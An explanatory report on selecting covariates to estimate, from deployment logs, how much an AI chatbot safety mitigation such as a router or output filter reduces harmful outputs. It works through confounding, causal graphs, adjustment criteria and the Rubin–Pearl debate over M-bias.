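# Choosing covariates to estimate a safety mitigation's effect from deployment logs

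## What is being estimated, and why a raw comparison of logs misleads

Companies add safety measures to AI chatbots that the public is already using, and afterwards they want to know whether the measures reduced harmful answers. The most readily available evidence is the deployment logs. Estimating a measure's effect from these logs is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what an action changes from what is merely correlated with it. Because companies did not assign the measure at random, messages that received it differ from messages that did not, often in ways that affect how likely a harmful answer is. An analyst therefore has to adjust the comparison using other variables in the logs, called covariates, and statisticians disagree about how to choose them.

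### Deployment logs and mitigations

A deployment log records real use of an AI system, including prompts, responses, timestamps, account data, and the scores and flags that automatic classifiers attach to messages. Most of these logs are private, but *WildChat* (2024) is a public set of more than a million conversations between users and a chatbot, with scrambled ("hashed") IP addresses and locations no finer than the state. The covariates an analyst can adjust for depend a good deal on how the operator kept the log. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later and larger release of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify users by account logins and cookies. They judged hashed addresses a far less reliable way to tell users apart, and discarded 677,000 WildChat conversations, most of them probably from shared networks. A covariate such as "number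 of earlier flagged messages from this user" is therefore partly guesswork in WildChat but reliable in the Copilot logs.

The mitigation is the safety measure whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. It may be a filter on outputs, an update to the model, or a router that passes certain messages to a safer model. For example, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), whichever model the user had picked. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that routing happens "on a per-message basis" and that the switch is temporary. Since the third message in a conversation may go to the safer model and the fourth may not, the natural unit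 of analysis is a single message with its response.

Developers publish effects measured on real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that, after a model update, responses fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several mental-health areas. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. It warned that its estimates of how common such messages are might change materially as its measurement methods and its users' behaviour changed.

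Tests outside real traffic are easier to control, but they don't measure a mitigation's effect in deployment. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers a later mitigation, short notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into another. It reports improvements of 39% and 52% in safe responses across conversations, measured on scenarios that imitate high-risk situations. Deployment logs are needed to find out how often users meet such situations, and in what form.

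A randomised experiment on live traffic would settle much of this, but there are often obstacles to running one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, set out to measure whether users abandon a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request, and gave three reasons for not experimenting: a trial would mean deliberately answering risky prompts that the model would otherwise refuse, it could not cover models no longer in service, and companies that rent a model from a provider have no control over its refusals. An experiment on a safety router raises a similar problem, since some users who show signs of distress would have to go without the router.

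### The effect, defined

For each message, imagine two responses: the one it would get with the mitigation and the one it would get without. Let Y(1) equal 1 if the response with the mitigation would be harmful and 0 if it would not, and define Y(0) in the same way for the response without. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. The average effect of the mitigation is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

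where E stands for the average over all messages. In words, it is the harmful-output rate if every message had the mitigation, minus the rate if none had. A negative value means that the mitigation prevents harm.

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can draw a harmful response on one occasion and a harmless one on the next. A mitigation's effect can still be defined if, as Hernán and Robins (2024) allow in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, each unit has a probability of the outcome under each treatment. The effect is then the difference between the average probabilities. An average effect of zero can conceal effects on individuals. In the book's opening example, twenty relatives of Zeus may or may not receive heart transplants. Ten would die if all of them had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, yet the operation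 would kill six of them and save six others. A mitigation with no average effect could likewise make as many responses harmful as it makes harmless.

Let A equal 1 if a message had the mitigation and 0 if it did not, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the message's potential outcomes with and without it. The recorded outcome Y is Y(1) when A = 1 and Y(0) when A = 0, so no log contains both potential outcomes for any message. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) start from the same problem in *Causal LLM Routing*, which studies routers that balance quality against cost. They consider it prohibitively expensive to run every query through every model, and ordinary logs hold only the result from the model that the router chose. They call the distortion that past routing decisions cause in such data "treatment bias".

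The definition assumes that "with the mitigation" means one thing, which is not always true. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company had been directing sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, and would instead send them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. An "effect of routing" estimated from logs that span this change blends two effects, and its size depends on how many messages were routed each way.

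It also assumes that applying the mitigation to one message does not affect the outcomes of other messages, a condition called no interference. This is doubtful within a conversation, because a calmer reply to the third message may change what the user writes in the fourth. Kireyev reduced the problem by treating a whole conversation as the unit and looking only at the first response and whether the user then continued, but conceded that the condition is still an approximation when the same user appears repeatedly. Standard errors that account for repeated users correct the stated uncertainty but do not remove the interference. Safety notes that carry over between conversations would increase it, since a mitigation applied on Monday could then affect a response on Thursday.

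### A router that seems to multiply harm

Suppose a log of 100,000 messages, of which 90,000 are low-risk and 10,000 high-risk. A router applies the mitigation to 10% of the low-risk messages and to 80% of the high-risk ones. Without the mitigation, 0.2% of low-risk messages and 5% of high-risk messages lead to harmful outputs. With it, the rates are 0.1% and 2.5%. The mitigation halves harm in both groups, and the log then looks like this:

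| | Low-risk | High-risk | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the mitigation | 9,000 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Messages without the mitigation | 81,000 | 2,000 | 83,000 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 162 | 100 | 262 |

An analyst who ignores risk and reads only the last column finds a harm rate of 209/17,000 (1.229%) with the mitigation and 262/83,000 (0.316%) without it. The mitigation appears to multiply the harm rate by 3.9.

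The raw comparison misleads because the treated messages were riskier to begin with. High-risk messages make up 47% of the treated messages and only 2.4% of the untreated ones. Without the mitigation, the 17,000 messages the router picked would have produced 18 + 400 = 418 harmful outputs, a rate of 2.46%, nearly eight times the rate among the messages it left alone. This is confounding, a difference in harm between messages with and without the mitigation that would exist even if the mitigation did nothing. In a randomised experiment, the two groups would have had the same expected harm rate under the same treatment, a property that Hernán and Robins call exchangeability. The groups here lack that property because the router selected riskier messages for treatment.

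In a hypothetical case from the same textbook, aspirin halves the risk of death, but doctors prefer to prescribe it to patients at high cardiovascular risk, so people who take aspirin die 1.5 times as often as people who don't. According to the textbook, a doctor who withheld aspirin because of that raw figure would be sued for malpractice. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem for the quality of a chatbot's answers. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a naive comparison of logged outcomes can make the larger model look worse.

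Comparing the weeks before a launch with the weeks after it has the same problem, because the users may have changed in between. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The share of simple information look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and the shift came mostly from new users who differed from earlier ones. If a mitigation had launched in the middle of that period, the before-and-after difference would have included the effect of this change in requests. The published ChatGPT figures compare rates within sensitive areas, which removes some of this effect but leaves any drift within each area. OpenAI also observed the 65% reduction for self-harm while rolling out the improved model together with additional safeguards, so the reduction cannot be credited to the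 model update alone.

### Causal graphs and the paths in them

To decide what needs correcting, analysts often draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The graph for the router has arrows from risk to mitigation, from risk to harm, and from mitigation to harm. *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025) points out that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. Analysts who include an arrow assume only that one variable may directly affect another, whereas those who leave it out assume there is no direct effect. They draw the graph from knowledge of how the system works, because they cannot derive it from the log.

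A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Every path consists of three patterns.

In a **fork**, one variable causes two others. Message risk is the middle of a fork because it causes the router to apply the mitigation and also makes harm more likely (mitigation ← risk → harm). The fork makes mitigation and harm correlated even when neither affects the other. Adjusting for risk, which means comparing only messages of equal risk, removes this correlation.

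In a **chain**, one variable affects a second, which then affects a third. If the safer model refuses more requests, and refusals are seldom harmful, then mitigation → refusal → harm is a chain, and refusing is part of how the mitigation reduces harm. An analyst who compares only messages with the same refusal status leaves that part of the benefit out of the estimate.

A **collider** is a variable that two arrows on the same path point into. Unlike the other variables on a path, it blocks the path until someone adjusts for it. Suppose the system sets a "needs review" flag on every message the router touched and on every harmful output, and that 1% of responses are harmful with or without the mitigation. Among flagged messages, 1% of the treated ones are harmful, but all of the untreated ones are, because an untreated message is flagged only if its output is harmful. Comparing only flagged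 messages would therefore make a useless mitigation appear to cut the rate of harm from 100% to 1%.

The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* gives the general rule that a set of covariates blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. Gardos (2026), in *Causal Inference II recap*, tells students to adjust for forks but not for colliders or mediators, a mediator being the middle of a chain from treatment to outcome. This advice is sound but incomplete, because not every chain is a route by which the mitigation works. Suppose an operator extends an output filter to more users during a week of alarming news, and the same news brings in more dangerous requests. This creates the path filter ← news → type of request → harm. Type of request is in the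 middle of a chain here, and adjusting for it is harmless and useful because it blocks the path. Adjusting for the news week instead would also block it, so there is no need to adjust for both.

That path is a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the mitigation. Confounding appears in a graph as open back-door paths. A set of covariates is sufficient if adjusting for it removes all confounding, and a graph may have several sufficient sets or none. This report explains the back-door criterion, a test for finding them, alongside the case for small sets.

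### The adjustment formula

Let C stand for a sufficient set. The rate of harm if every message had treatment a (1 for the mitigation, 0 for none) is then

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c).

The formula calculates the harm rate among messages that had treatment a, separately for each value c of the covariates C, and averages these rates using each value's share of all messages. Didelez derives it in three steps. First, the overall rate of Y(a) is an average of its rates within the values of C, by the ordinary rules of probability. Second, messages with and without the mitigation are exchangeable within each value of C, so the rate of Y(a) among all messages with that value equals the rate among those that had treatment a. Third, Y(a) for those treated messages is the outcome in the log.

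In the router example C is the risk level, and the formula gives:

- without the mitigation, 0.2% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.68%
- with the mitigation, 0.1% × 0.9 + 2.5% × 0.1 = 0.34%

The formula gives the correct result, that the mitigation halves harm. The raw comparison uses the same four rates with the wrong weights. For treated messages, it weights each risk level by its share of the treated messages instead of its share of the whole log, which gives 0.1% × 0.53 + 2.5% × 0.47, or about 1.23%.

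The average effect is a fall of 0.34 percentage points, or 340 fewer harmful outputs per 100,000 messages if the router covered all of them. It covers only 17,000, and a developer might reasonably care more about those. Among them, the mitigation cut harmful outputs from 418 to 209, a fall of 1.23 percentage points. This is the average effect on the treated, which Kireyev estimated for refusals. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because the router concentrates on messages where there is more harm to prevent. A report that gives one without saying which can mislead readers by a factor of more than three.

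### Propensity scores and overlap

The propensity score is the probability that a message receives the mitigation, given its covariates. In the example it is 0.1 for low-risk messages and 0.8 for high-risk ones. Another way to get the same answer is to weight each treated message by one divided by its score. The 9 harmful outputs among treated low-risk messages then count as 90, and the 200 among high-risk ones as 250, for a total of 340 per 100,000 messages. For untreated messages, the weight is one divided by the probability of not receiving the mitigation, which gives 162/0.9 + 100/0.2 = 680. With two risk levels, neither method has an advantage. With many covariates, the score is convenient because it combines them into a single number.

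Both methods require overlap, meaning that every kind of message had some chance of being treated and some chance of being left untreated. If the router caught all 10,000 high-risk messages, the log would contain no untreated high-risk messages from which to estimate the 5% in the formula. A statistical model would still produce a figure by extrapolating from low-risk messages, which is worse than having no figure. Overlap can also exist but be too thin to use. In Kireyev's data, one model, Llama-2-13b-chat, refused 68% of the risky prompts, and he left it out of his main results because too few unrefused conversations remained for comparison.

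Analysts can check overlap in the log, for example by plotting the estimated propensity scores of treated and untreated messages side by side. Didelez notes that overlap is the only main assumption that can be checked from the data. Whether C is sufficient depends on potential outcomes that nobody recorded, so analysts cannot check it however many messages they log.

### Which covariates belong in C

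The example had only one covariate, which was sufficient by assumption. A real log contains hundreds of candidates: the language and length of the prompt, the hour, the country, the age of the account, the user's earlier flags, the outputs of a dozen classifiers. The text alone can supply even more. Kireyev represented each opening message by 1,024 numbers and added a moderation score. Even so, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding for routers.

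Statisticians recommend two main ways to choose covariates. The first is to draw the causal graph and adjust for the smallest set of covariates that it shows to be sufficient. People who take this view worry about including a harmful covariate, which *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) describes as a variable whose addition moves the estimate away from the effect it is supposed to represent. The second is to adjust for everything measured before the mitigation acted that might plausibly confound the comparison. Its supporters worry about omitting a confounder, as when an analyst ignores risk and concludes that a good router quadruples harm.

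Both camps would normally leave out the review flag, because the mitigation itself helps to set it. They disagree about covariates whose values were fixed before the mitigation. *Confounder Selection* (Guo, Lundborg and Zhao, 2022) traces much of this disagreement to an assumption they seldom state about whether the measured covariates include all the relevant ones. If they do, adjusting for all of them is sufficient. If some relevant causes are missing from the log, a covariate fixed before the mitigation can still be a collider between two of those missing causes, and adjusting for it can introduce a new bias.

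## The case for the smallest sufficient set

People who favour small adjustment sets think each covariate needs a reason to be included. In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the back-door criterion, which gives a way to find those reasons, and epidemiologists such as Sander Greenland took up causal graphs for the same purpose. Cinelli and colleagues complain that most statistics and econometrics textbooks warn against omitting "relevant" variables without explaining which are relevant or which add bias, so readers may conclude that more controls are always better.

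### The back-door criterion

A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through others, and its ancestors are all the variables that affect it. With A again standing for the mitigation and Y for the harmful output, a set of covariates C satisfies the back-door criterion if

1. no member of C is a descendant of A, and
2. C blocks every back-door path from A to Y.

Pearl proved that the adjustment formula then gives the correct harm rates, whatever the strength or mathematical form of the relationships in the graph. Condition 1 excludes variables such as refusal and the review flag. Condition 2 removes the confounding, and an analyst can test it by erasing every arrow that leaves A and checking whether C blocks all the remaining paths between A and Y.

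The criterion applies to the whole set, so an analyst cannot build a sufficient set by approving covariates one at a time. A covariate that is useful in one set may be redundant in another, or may introduce bias unless another covariate is also included.

### What the complete criterion adds

A set that passes the back-door criterion is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail it. Suppose the safer model runs in a slower data centre, and the delay has no other connection with harm. Response time is then a descendant of the mitigation, so condition 1 forbids it, yet adjusting for it would introduce no bias. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, closed this gap. For a single treatment, their adjustment criterion requires that

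1. no member of C lies on a causal path from A to Y, or descends from a variable on one (A itself aside), and
2. C blocks every non-causal path between A and Y.

A causal path is one whose arrows all point from A towards Y. Response time passes because it isn't on such a path, but refusal fails, as does the review flag, which is a descendant of Y.

Shpitser and colleagues proved that the criterion is complete, meaning that the adjustment formula is right for every pattern of data the graph allows if and only if the set passes. They also proved that removing the treatment's descendants from any sufficient set leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. Analysts who refuse to adjust for anything the mitigation could have changed can therefore still remove confounding whenever adjustment can remove it.

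The back-door criterion is enough in practice for one mitigation, but it can fall short when an operator launches a router and an output filter together and wants their joint effect. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2018) compares it with a complete criterion on random graphs. One test used 10,000 graphs of ten variables, each linked to about five others. The back-door criterion found a set that would identify the effect of two treatments on two outcomes in 1,033 of these graphs, and the complete criterion found one in 1,980. With one treatment and one outcome, the two criteria succeeded in the same number of graphs in every configuration.

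### A router graph, worked through

Consider a log with five covariates. The prompt P determines a risk score S, and the router uses S when it decides whether to apply the mitigation A. The prompt also affects whether the output is harmful, Y. The date D affects both A, because the operator extended the router gradually, and Y, because the underlying model changed in the meantime. App version V affects only A, since old versions of the app cannot switch models. Account type T affects only P. The arrows are

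- T → P → S → A
- P → Y
- A ← D → Y
- V → A
- A → Y, the effect to be estimated.

To find a minimal sufficient set, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. **List the back-door paths.** There are two, A ← S ← P → Y and A ← D → Y. The arrow from V into A starts no path to Y, because V has no other connection.
2. **Find what blocks each path.** S or P blocks the first, and only D blocks the second.
3. **Start from a set that blocks both.** All five covariates together do, since no covariate here is a collider.
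4. **Try dropping each covariate.** T and V can go, because neither blocks anything. If the analyst next tries S, it can go too, because P still blocks the first path. P and D must then stay.

The result is {P, D}. An analyst who tried removing P before S would have ended with {S, D}. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets, but 12 of the 32 possible sets are sufficient. One of the 12 is the full set, so adjusting for all five covariates causes no bias in this graph, and the argument for a smaller set has to be based on something other than bias.

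The score S works as a covariate because everything that links the prompt to the router passes through it. S has no influence on harm, so it is not a confounder in the everyday sense.

Some invented numbers show what happens when a set is incomplete. Suppose 10% of prompts are dangerous, and the score is high for 90% of these and for 10% of the rest. Half the messages date from before an update to the underlying model. Before the update and without the mitigation, 8% of dangerous prompts and 0.2% of other prompts lead to harm. The update halves both rates, and the mitigation halves whatever rate applies. The router treats 40% of high-score and 10% of low-score messages before the update, and 80% and 20% after it. The adjustment formula then gives these results:

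| Covariates adjusted for | Harm rate with the mitigation | Harm rate without it | Apparent change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691% | 0.540% | +28% |
| D | 0.778% | 0.514% | +51% |
| S | 0.327% | 0.831% | −61% |
| S and D | 0.368% | 0.735% | −50% |
| P and D | 0.368% | 0.735% | −50% |

Both minimal sets recover the true effect, but adjusting for date alone gives a worse estimate than adjusting for nothing. The router sends risky prompts to the mitigation more often, which makes the mitigation look harmful. The model update came when more messages were being routed, which makes the mitigation look helpful. These biases partly cancel, so adjusting only for date removes the second and leaves the first at full size. "Adjust for what you can" is therefore poor advice if it means adjusting for only some of the confounders.

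### Minimal is not the same as fewest

A sufficient set is minimal if no covariate can be dropped without making it insufficient. A minimum set has the fewest covariates of any sufficient set. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can have more covariates than a minimum one.

van der Zander and colleagues illustrate the difference with a graph for the effect of low education on diabetes. Family income affects a person's education and the mother's risk of diabetes. The mother's diabetes is linked to the child's, and the mother's genetic risk affects both. Adjusting for family income alone is sufficient. An analyst without income data might adjust for the mother's diabetes, but this is a collider between income and genetic risk, so adjusting for it opens a new path, and the analyst must add genetic risk to close it. The set {mother's diabetes, mother's genetic risk} is minimal, since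 neither member can be dropped, but it has two members where {family income} has one.

Counting covariates can also mislead, because some are harder to measure or adjust for than others. Questionnaires record family income cheaply, but people with high incomes may be unwilling to report it. Measuring genetic risk requires the mothers' genomes, but the result is fairly reliable. In the router graph, {S, D} and {P, D} both have two members, but S is a single number and P is an entire text, which is hard to convert into something an analyst can adjust for. The algorithms of van der Zander and colleagues therefore let the user assign a weight to each covariate and search for the sufficient set with the lowest total weight.

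### How software finds the sets

Working by eye soon becomes impossible. Runge (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Graphical Conditions for Optimal Adjustment Sets*, points out that a single confounding path through five variables can be blocked by 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different subsets of them, and a large graph can have an enormous number of paths. DAGitty, a free program that runs in a web browser or in the statistics language R, avoids listing paths at all. It uses the methods of van der Zander and colleagues, which for one treatment amount to this:

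1. Delete the arrows out of A that begin causal paths to Y, so that only confounding can still connect the two.
2. Rule out as covariates all variables on the causal paths and their descendants.
3. Take every remaining measured ancestor of A or Y. If any sufficient set exists, this one is sufficient. If it fails, no adjustment for the measured covariates will work, and the search is over.
4. To find minimal sets, keep only A, Y and their ancestors, draw a line between any two variables that affect the same third variable, and turn all arrows into plain lines. A set of permitted covariates is now sufficient if removing it leaves no route from A to Y.

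In the router graph, the fourth step joins S, D and V to one another because all three affect A. It also joins P to D because both affect Y. D is directly connected to both A and Y, so any sufficient set must include it. After D is removed, every remaining route from A to Y passes through S and then P, so removing either one blocks them all. The program returns {S, D} and {P, D}, the same sets the analyst found by hand.

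The time to find one minimal set grows at most with the square of the number of variables, and the time to find the cheapest set grows with the cube. Listing every minimal set can take far longer because there may be so many. If a graph has k separate confounding paths and either of two covariates could block each one, it has at least 2ᵏ minimal sets. Van der Zander and colleagues searched for adjustment sets in random graphs of up to 2,000 variables, more than any analyst is likely to draw.

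Dropping covariates one at a time is a legitimate shortcut, because van der Zander and colleagues show that when no single covariate can be dropped, no pair can be dropped together either. But the order can matter if the starting set contains a collider that affects neither A nor Y. Such a collider has to be dropped first, because it may make another covariate seem necessary while it remains in the set. Starting with only ancestors of A and Y, as in the third step, avoids this problem.

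Given a graph, Cinelli and colleagues conclude, the choice of controls "has been automatized". The remaining work is to draw the graph.

### What a small set saves

The criteria distinguish sufficient sets from insufficient ones, but neither ranks sufficient sets by size. The reason to prefer a small sufficient set is that large ones have drawbacks. Guo and colleagues treat removing confounding as the primary aim of covariate selection and list several secondary aims, including transparency, stability, and limiting the expense and ethical burden of collecting data. They cite Greenland and others on the benefits of fewer dimensions.

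Using more covariates from deployment logs also raises privacy concerns. To adjust for {S, D}, an operator has to keep a score and a date for each message. Adjusting for all five covariates means also keeping the prompt, account type and app version, perhaps for months, and letting analysts read them. If the operator deletes prompts after thirty days, {S, D} may be the only sufficient set left for a study of the past year.

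A small set also makes overlap easier to achieve. Old app versions cannot switch models, so none of their messages received the mitigation. An analyst who adjusts for V has no treated messages to compare them with and must discard them or extrapolate. An analyst who adjusts for {S, D} can compare them with treated messages of the same score and date from newer versions, which is legitimate if version affects harm only through routing. The problem grows quickly with the number of covariates. Twenty yes-or-no covariates divide a log into more than a million groups, most of which would be empty in a log of 100,000 messages, whereas ten bands of risk score and 26 weeks make 260 groups. However, if the router treats every message above a fixed score and none below it, there is no overlap in S, and dropping V and T will not create any.

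Finally, a graph makes the assumptions visible, so colleagues can dispute them. The router graph has no arrow from V to Y, which means assuming that the app version affects harm only through the router. An engineer may know that newer versions also give the model different default instructions. Adding the arrow creates the back-door path A ← V → Y, so every sufficient set must then include V. The graph also lacks an arrow from D to P, although the mix of requests drifts over time, as Hicke and Tomlinson found for Bing Copilot. This omission is harmless because both minimal sets already contain D, which blocks the paths the arrow would create.

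However, the smallest set sometimes gives a less precise estimate. Van der Zander and colleagues note that an analyst may want to keep an unnecessary covariate because it predicts the outcome well.

### If the graph is wrong

A covariate set derived from a causal graph is only as good as the graph. In *Confounder Selection via Iterative Graph Expansion*, Guo and Zhao (2023) write that an analyst using the back-door criterion must think of every relevant variable (recorded or not), decide how they all affect one another, understand how a graph encodes those decisions, and draw the graph, or at least a large part of it. They call this "a formidable process in practice". Shpitser and colleagues, who work with graphs themselves, concede that precise causal relationships are very difficult to determine and that people find it much easier to talk about broad categories such as pre-treatment covariates.

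Two plausible mistakes in the router graph would each change which sets are sufficient. First, the score might also reflect earlier turns of the conversation, which the log does not contain and which directly make harm more likely. This creates a back-door path from A through S to the earlier turns and on to Y, which {S, D} blocks but {P, D} does not. Second, a keyword rule might send some prompts to the safer model whatever their score, which adds an arrow from P to A. In that case, {P, D} is sufficient and {S, D} is not. The larger set {P, S, D} is sufficient in both cases. A covariate that is redundant in the graph as drawn can therefore protect against an arrow the analyst forgot, an advantage of larger sets that the definition of minimality does not take into account.

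Defenders of small sets reply that adjusting for everything also assumes a causal graph but leaves it unstated. The rule "adjust for all measured pre-treatment covariates" is guaranteed to work if those covariates are jointly sufficient, a guarantee Guo and colleagues call "just a tautology". An analyst who adjusts for all five covariates in the log has assumed that no unrecorded variable affects both the routing and the harm through a path the five leave open, and that none of the five is a collider between unrecorded causes (the structure known as M-bias). Weaker rules require only that some subset of the covariates be sufficient, but Guo and Zhao observe that verifying even this can be as hard as selecting the confounders.

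The reply correctly shows that both sides rely on causal assumptions that the log cannot confirm, but it does not show that these assumptions are equally demanding. {S, D} assumes no arrow from P to A and none from V to Y, while the full set tolerates both. In exchange, an explicit graph makes it possible to find a mistaken assumption.

Nor does the analyst need the whole graph. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, extended the complete criterion to graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown or hidden common causes may exist. Their version has three conditions:

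- **Amenability:** every path that might be causal begins with an arrow that certainly leaves A and that conceals no hidden common cause.
- **Forbidden set:** C contains no variable that might lie on such a path after A, or might descend from one that does.
- **Blocking:** C blocks the non-causal paths.

A set that passes is sufficient in every complete graph compatible with the partial one. In the router example, {S, D} and {P, D} are sufficient whether account type shapes the prompts people write or people with certain prompts in mind buy certain accounts, so an analyst doesn't need to know which is true. But not knowing whether A and Y have a hidden common cause can violate amenability, and then no choice of covariates helps.

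Guo and Zhao go further by not requiring a graph drawn in advance. The analyst starts with only the treatment and the outcome, and identifies covariates that would block the influence of their common causes on at least one of the two. The analyst then does the same for each new pair of variables that might still be confounded, until no chain of possible confounding connects treatment to outcome. For the router, an analyst could first choose S and D, then check whether anything further confounds A with S, or A with D. In this graph nothing does, so the procedure stops at {S, D} and the analyst never has to consider account type. The resulting set is sufficient if the analyst's judgment at each step is correct.

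Operators of AI systems have an advantage over epidemiologists, who seldom know exactly why a doctor prescribed a drug. Van der Zander and colleagues note that the direct causes of a single treatment form a sufficient set if all of them are measured and the outcome is not among them. For a router, most of those causes are in the code and the rollout schedule. An engineer who reads both can list S, D and V with some confidence, and the graph then shows that V can be dropped. The list is less reliable when users can choose a model themselves, because their reasons for choosing it also cause A and may not be in the log.

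## The case for adjusting for every suspected confounder, and the rules in between

The case for a small covariate set depends on having a correct causal graph. Statisticians who prefer to adjust for everything measured before the mitigation doubt that anyone can draw one for a real log. They also think it is worse to leave out a confounder, which can reverse the result as in the first router example, than to include an unneeded covariate, which usually makes the estimate only slightly less precise.

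### Imitating an experiment

The inclusive view takes the randomised experiment as its model. Random assignment tends to balance every variable fixed beforehand, whether or not the log records it. An analyst of ordinary logs can reproduce that balance only for the variables the log records. Rubin (2008) argues that researchers must design observational studies to approximate randomised experiments, and do so without looking at any final outcomes. He adds that they will often have to reject a dataset because it lacks key covariates or its treated and untreated groups overlap too little.

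For a safety team, this means choosing the covariates before anyone computes a harm rate. Adjusting for everything measured beforehand suits such a plan because it leaves little to choose. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018) point out in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* that researchers who are free to pick their covariates may be tempted to fit many models and keep the ones that match their hopes. A developer who wants a filter to look effective has the same temptation, and could act on it just as easily by redrawing a causal graph.

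Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote two well-known statements of the inclusive view. Paul Rosenbaum, who introduced the propensity score with Rubin, wrote that "there is little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", meaning a variable that describes subjects before treatment. Rubin wrote that "the more conditional an assumption, the more generally acceptable it is". For example, it is easier to believe that treated and untreated messages are comparable when they agree on score, date, country and past flags than when they agree on the date alone. Rubin's principle does not hold in general, and a run of letters to a medical statistics journal made the exception famous.

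### The exchange in *Statistics in Medicine*

In 2007 Rubin published an article in *Statistics in Medicine* on designing observational studies to parallel randomised trials, with propensity scores as a main tool. The epidemiologist Ian Shrier wrote to the editor in 2008 to ask whether such methods could add bias to a comparison that had none. He had in mind the M-structure, named for its shape on paper:

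treatment ← U₁ → covariate ← U₂ → outcome

Nobody has recorded U₁ or U₂. The covariate precedes the treatment, but it is a collider, so the raw comparison is correct and adjusting for the covariate would bias it. Judea Pearl illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings more often when the coins match. The coins are independent, but someone who has heard the bell can learn about one coin by looking at the other.

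According to Sjölander (2009), in *Propensity scores and M‐structures*, Rubin's first reply clarified several points about propensity scores but did not discuss Shrier's question. Sjölander's own answer was that propensity score methods do induce a bias in the M-structure. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, gave the same answer and added that the score itself offers no protection against bias. In a very large sample, adjusting for a propensity score gives the same result, and the same bias, as adjusting directly for the covariates used to compute it. Messages with equal scores, though balanced on those covariates, may be badly unbalanced on anything the log did not record.

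Rubin rejected the criticism in his second reply, in 2009. Guo and colleagues quote him as saying he could not think of a credible real-life situation in which he would intentionally leave a true covariate substantially unbalanced. Pearl's rejoinder, *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009), is openly partisan, but it quotes Rubin's arguments before answering them.

One argument was that M-bias hardly ever happens, and Rubin compared it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its tip". Pearl replied that the bias comes from the structure of the graph and does not require finely tuned numbers. He conceded that a pure M-structure, free of any other confounding, may be rare, but he expected parts of larger graphs to have that shape all the time. His example came from Rubin's work on the US tobacco litigation, where seat-belt use was among the covariates. Wearing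 a seat belt has no effect on smoking or lung disease, but it reflects attitudes to social norms and health, some of which may affect smoking and others lung disease.

Rubin also argued from an example in which it would be silly to ignore the covariate, gender. Pearl replied that gender has no causes within most studies and therefore cannot be a collider, so the example is not relevant to Shrier's question.

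Finally, Rubin appealed to Bayesian statistics, which he took to require conditioning on every observed value. He called leaving some covariates out "nonscientific ad hockery". Pearl thought that a Bayesian should also use prior causal knowledge, including knowledge that conditioning on a certain variable would mislead. Bayesians already decline to adjust for variables on the path from treatment to outcome. He added that estimating an average effect over a whole population does not require estimating the effect separately at each level of a covariate. In the M-structure, one can estimate the overall effect from the data but not the effects within those levels.

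Shrier, Sjölander and Pearl were mathematically right that adjusting for a pre-treatment covariate can add bias. Rubin's position is stronger as practical advice, because analysts can seldom be sure that a variable like seat-belt use is only a collider and not also a proxy for an unmeasured confounder. Pearl wrote that after adjusting for such a variable, we would not know whether the overall bias had gone up or down. That uncertainty is as much a reason for caution about leaving the variable out as about including it.

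The argument moved to blogs in July 2009, when Pearl invited discussion of several questions, including whether M-bias is "merely a mathematical curiosity". The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (Gelman, 2009), and within two weeks he and Pearl were close to agreement. In their exchange, which Pearl published as *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (Pearl, 2009), Gelman accepted that Rubin would not put an instrument or an intermediate outcome into a propensity score but would use both elsewhere in a model. Pearl proposed a joint resolution that analysts should screen variables before including them in the score, and he listed the place of M-bias in Bayesian analysis as unsettled.

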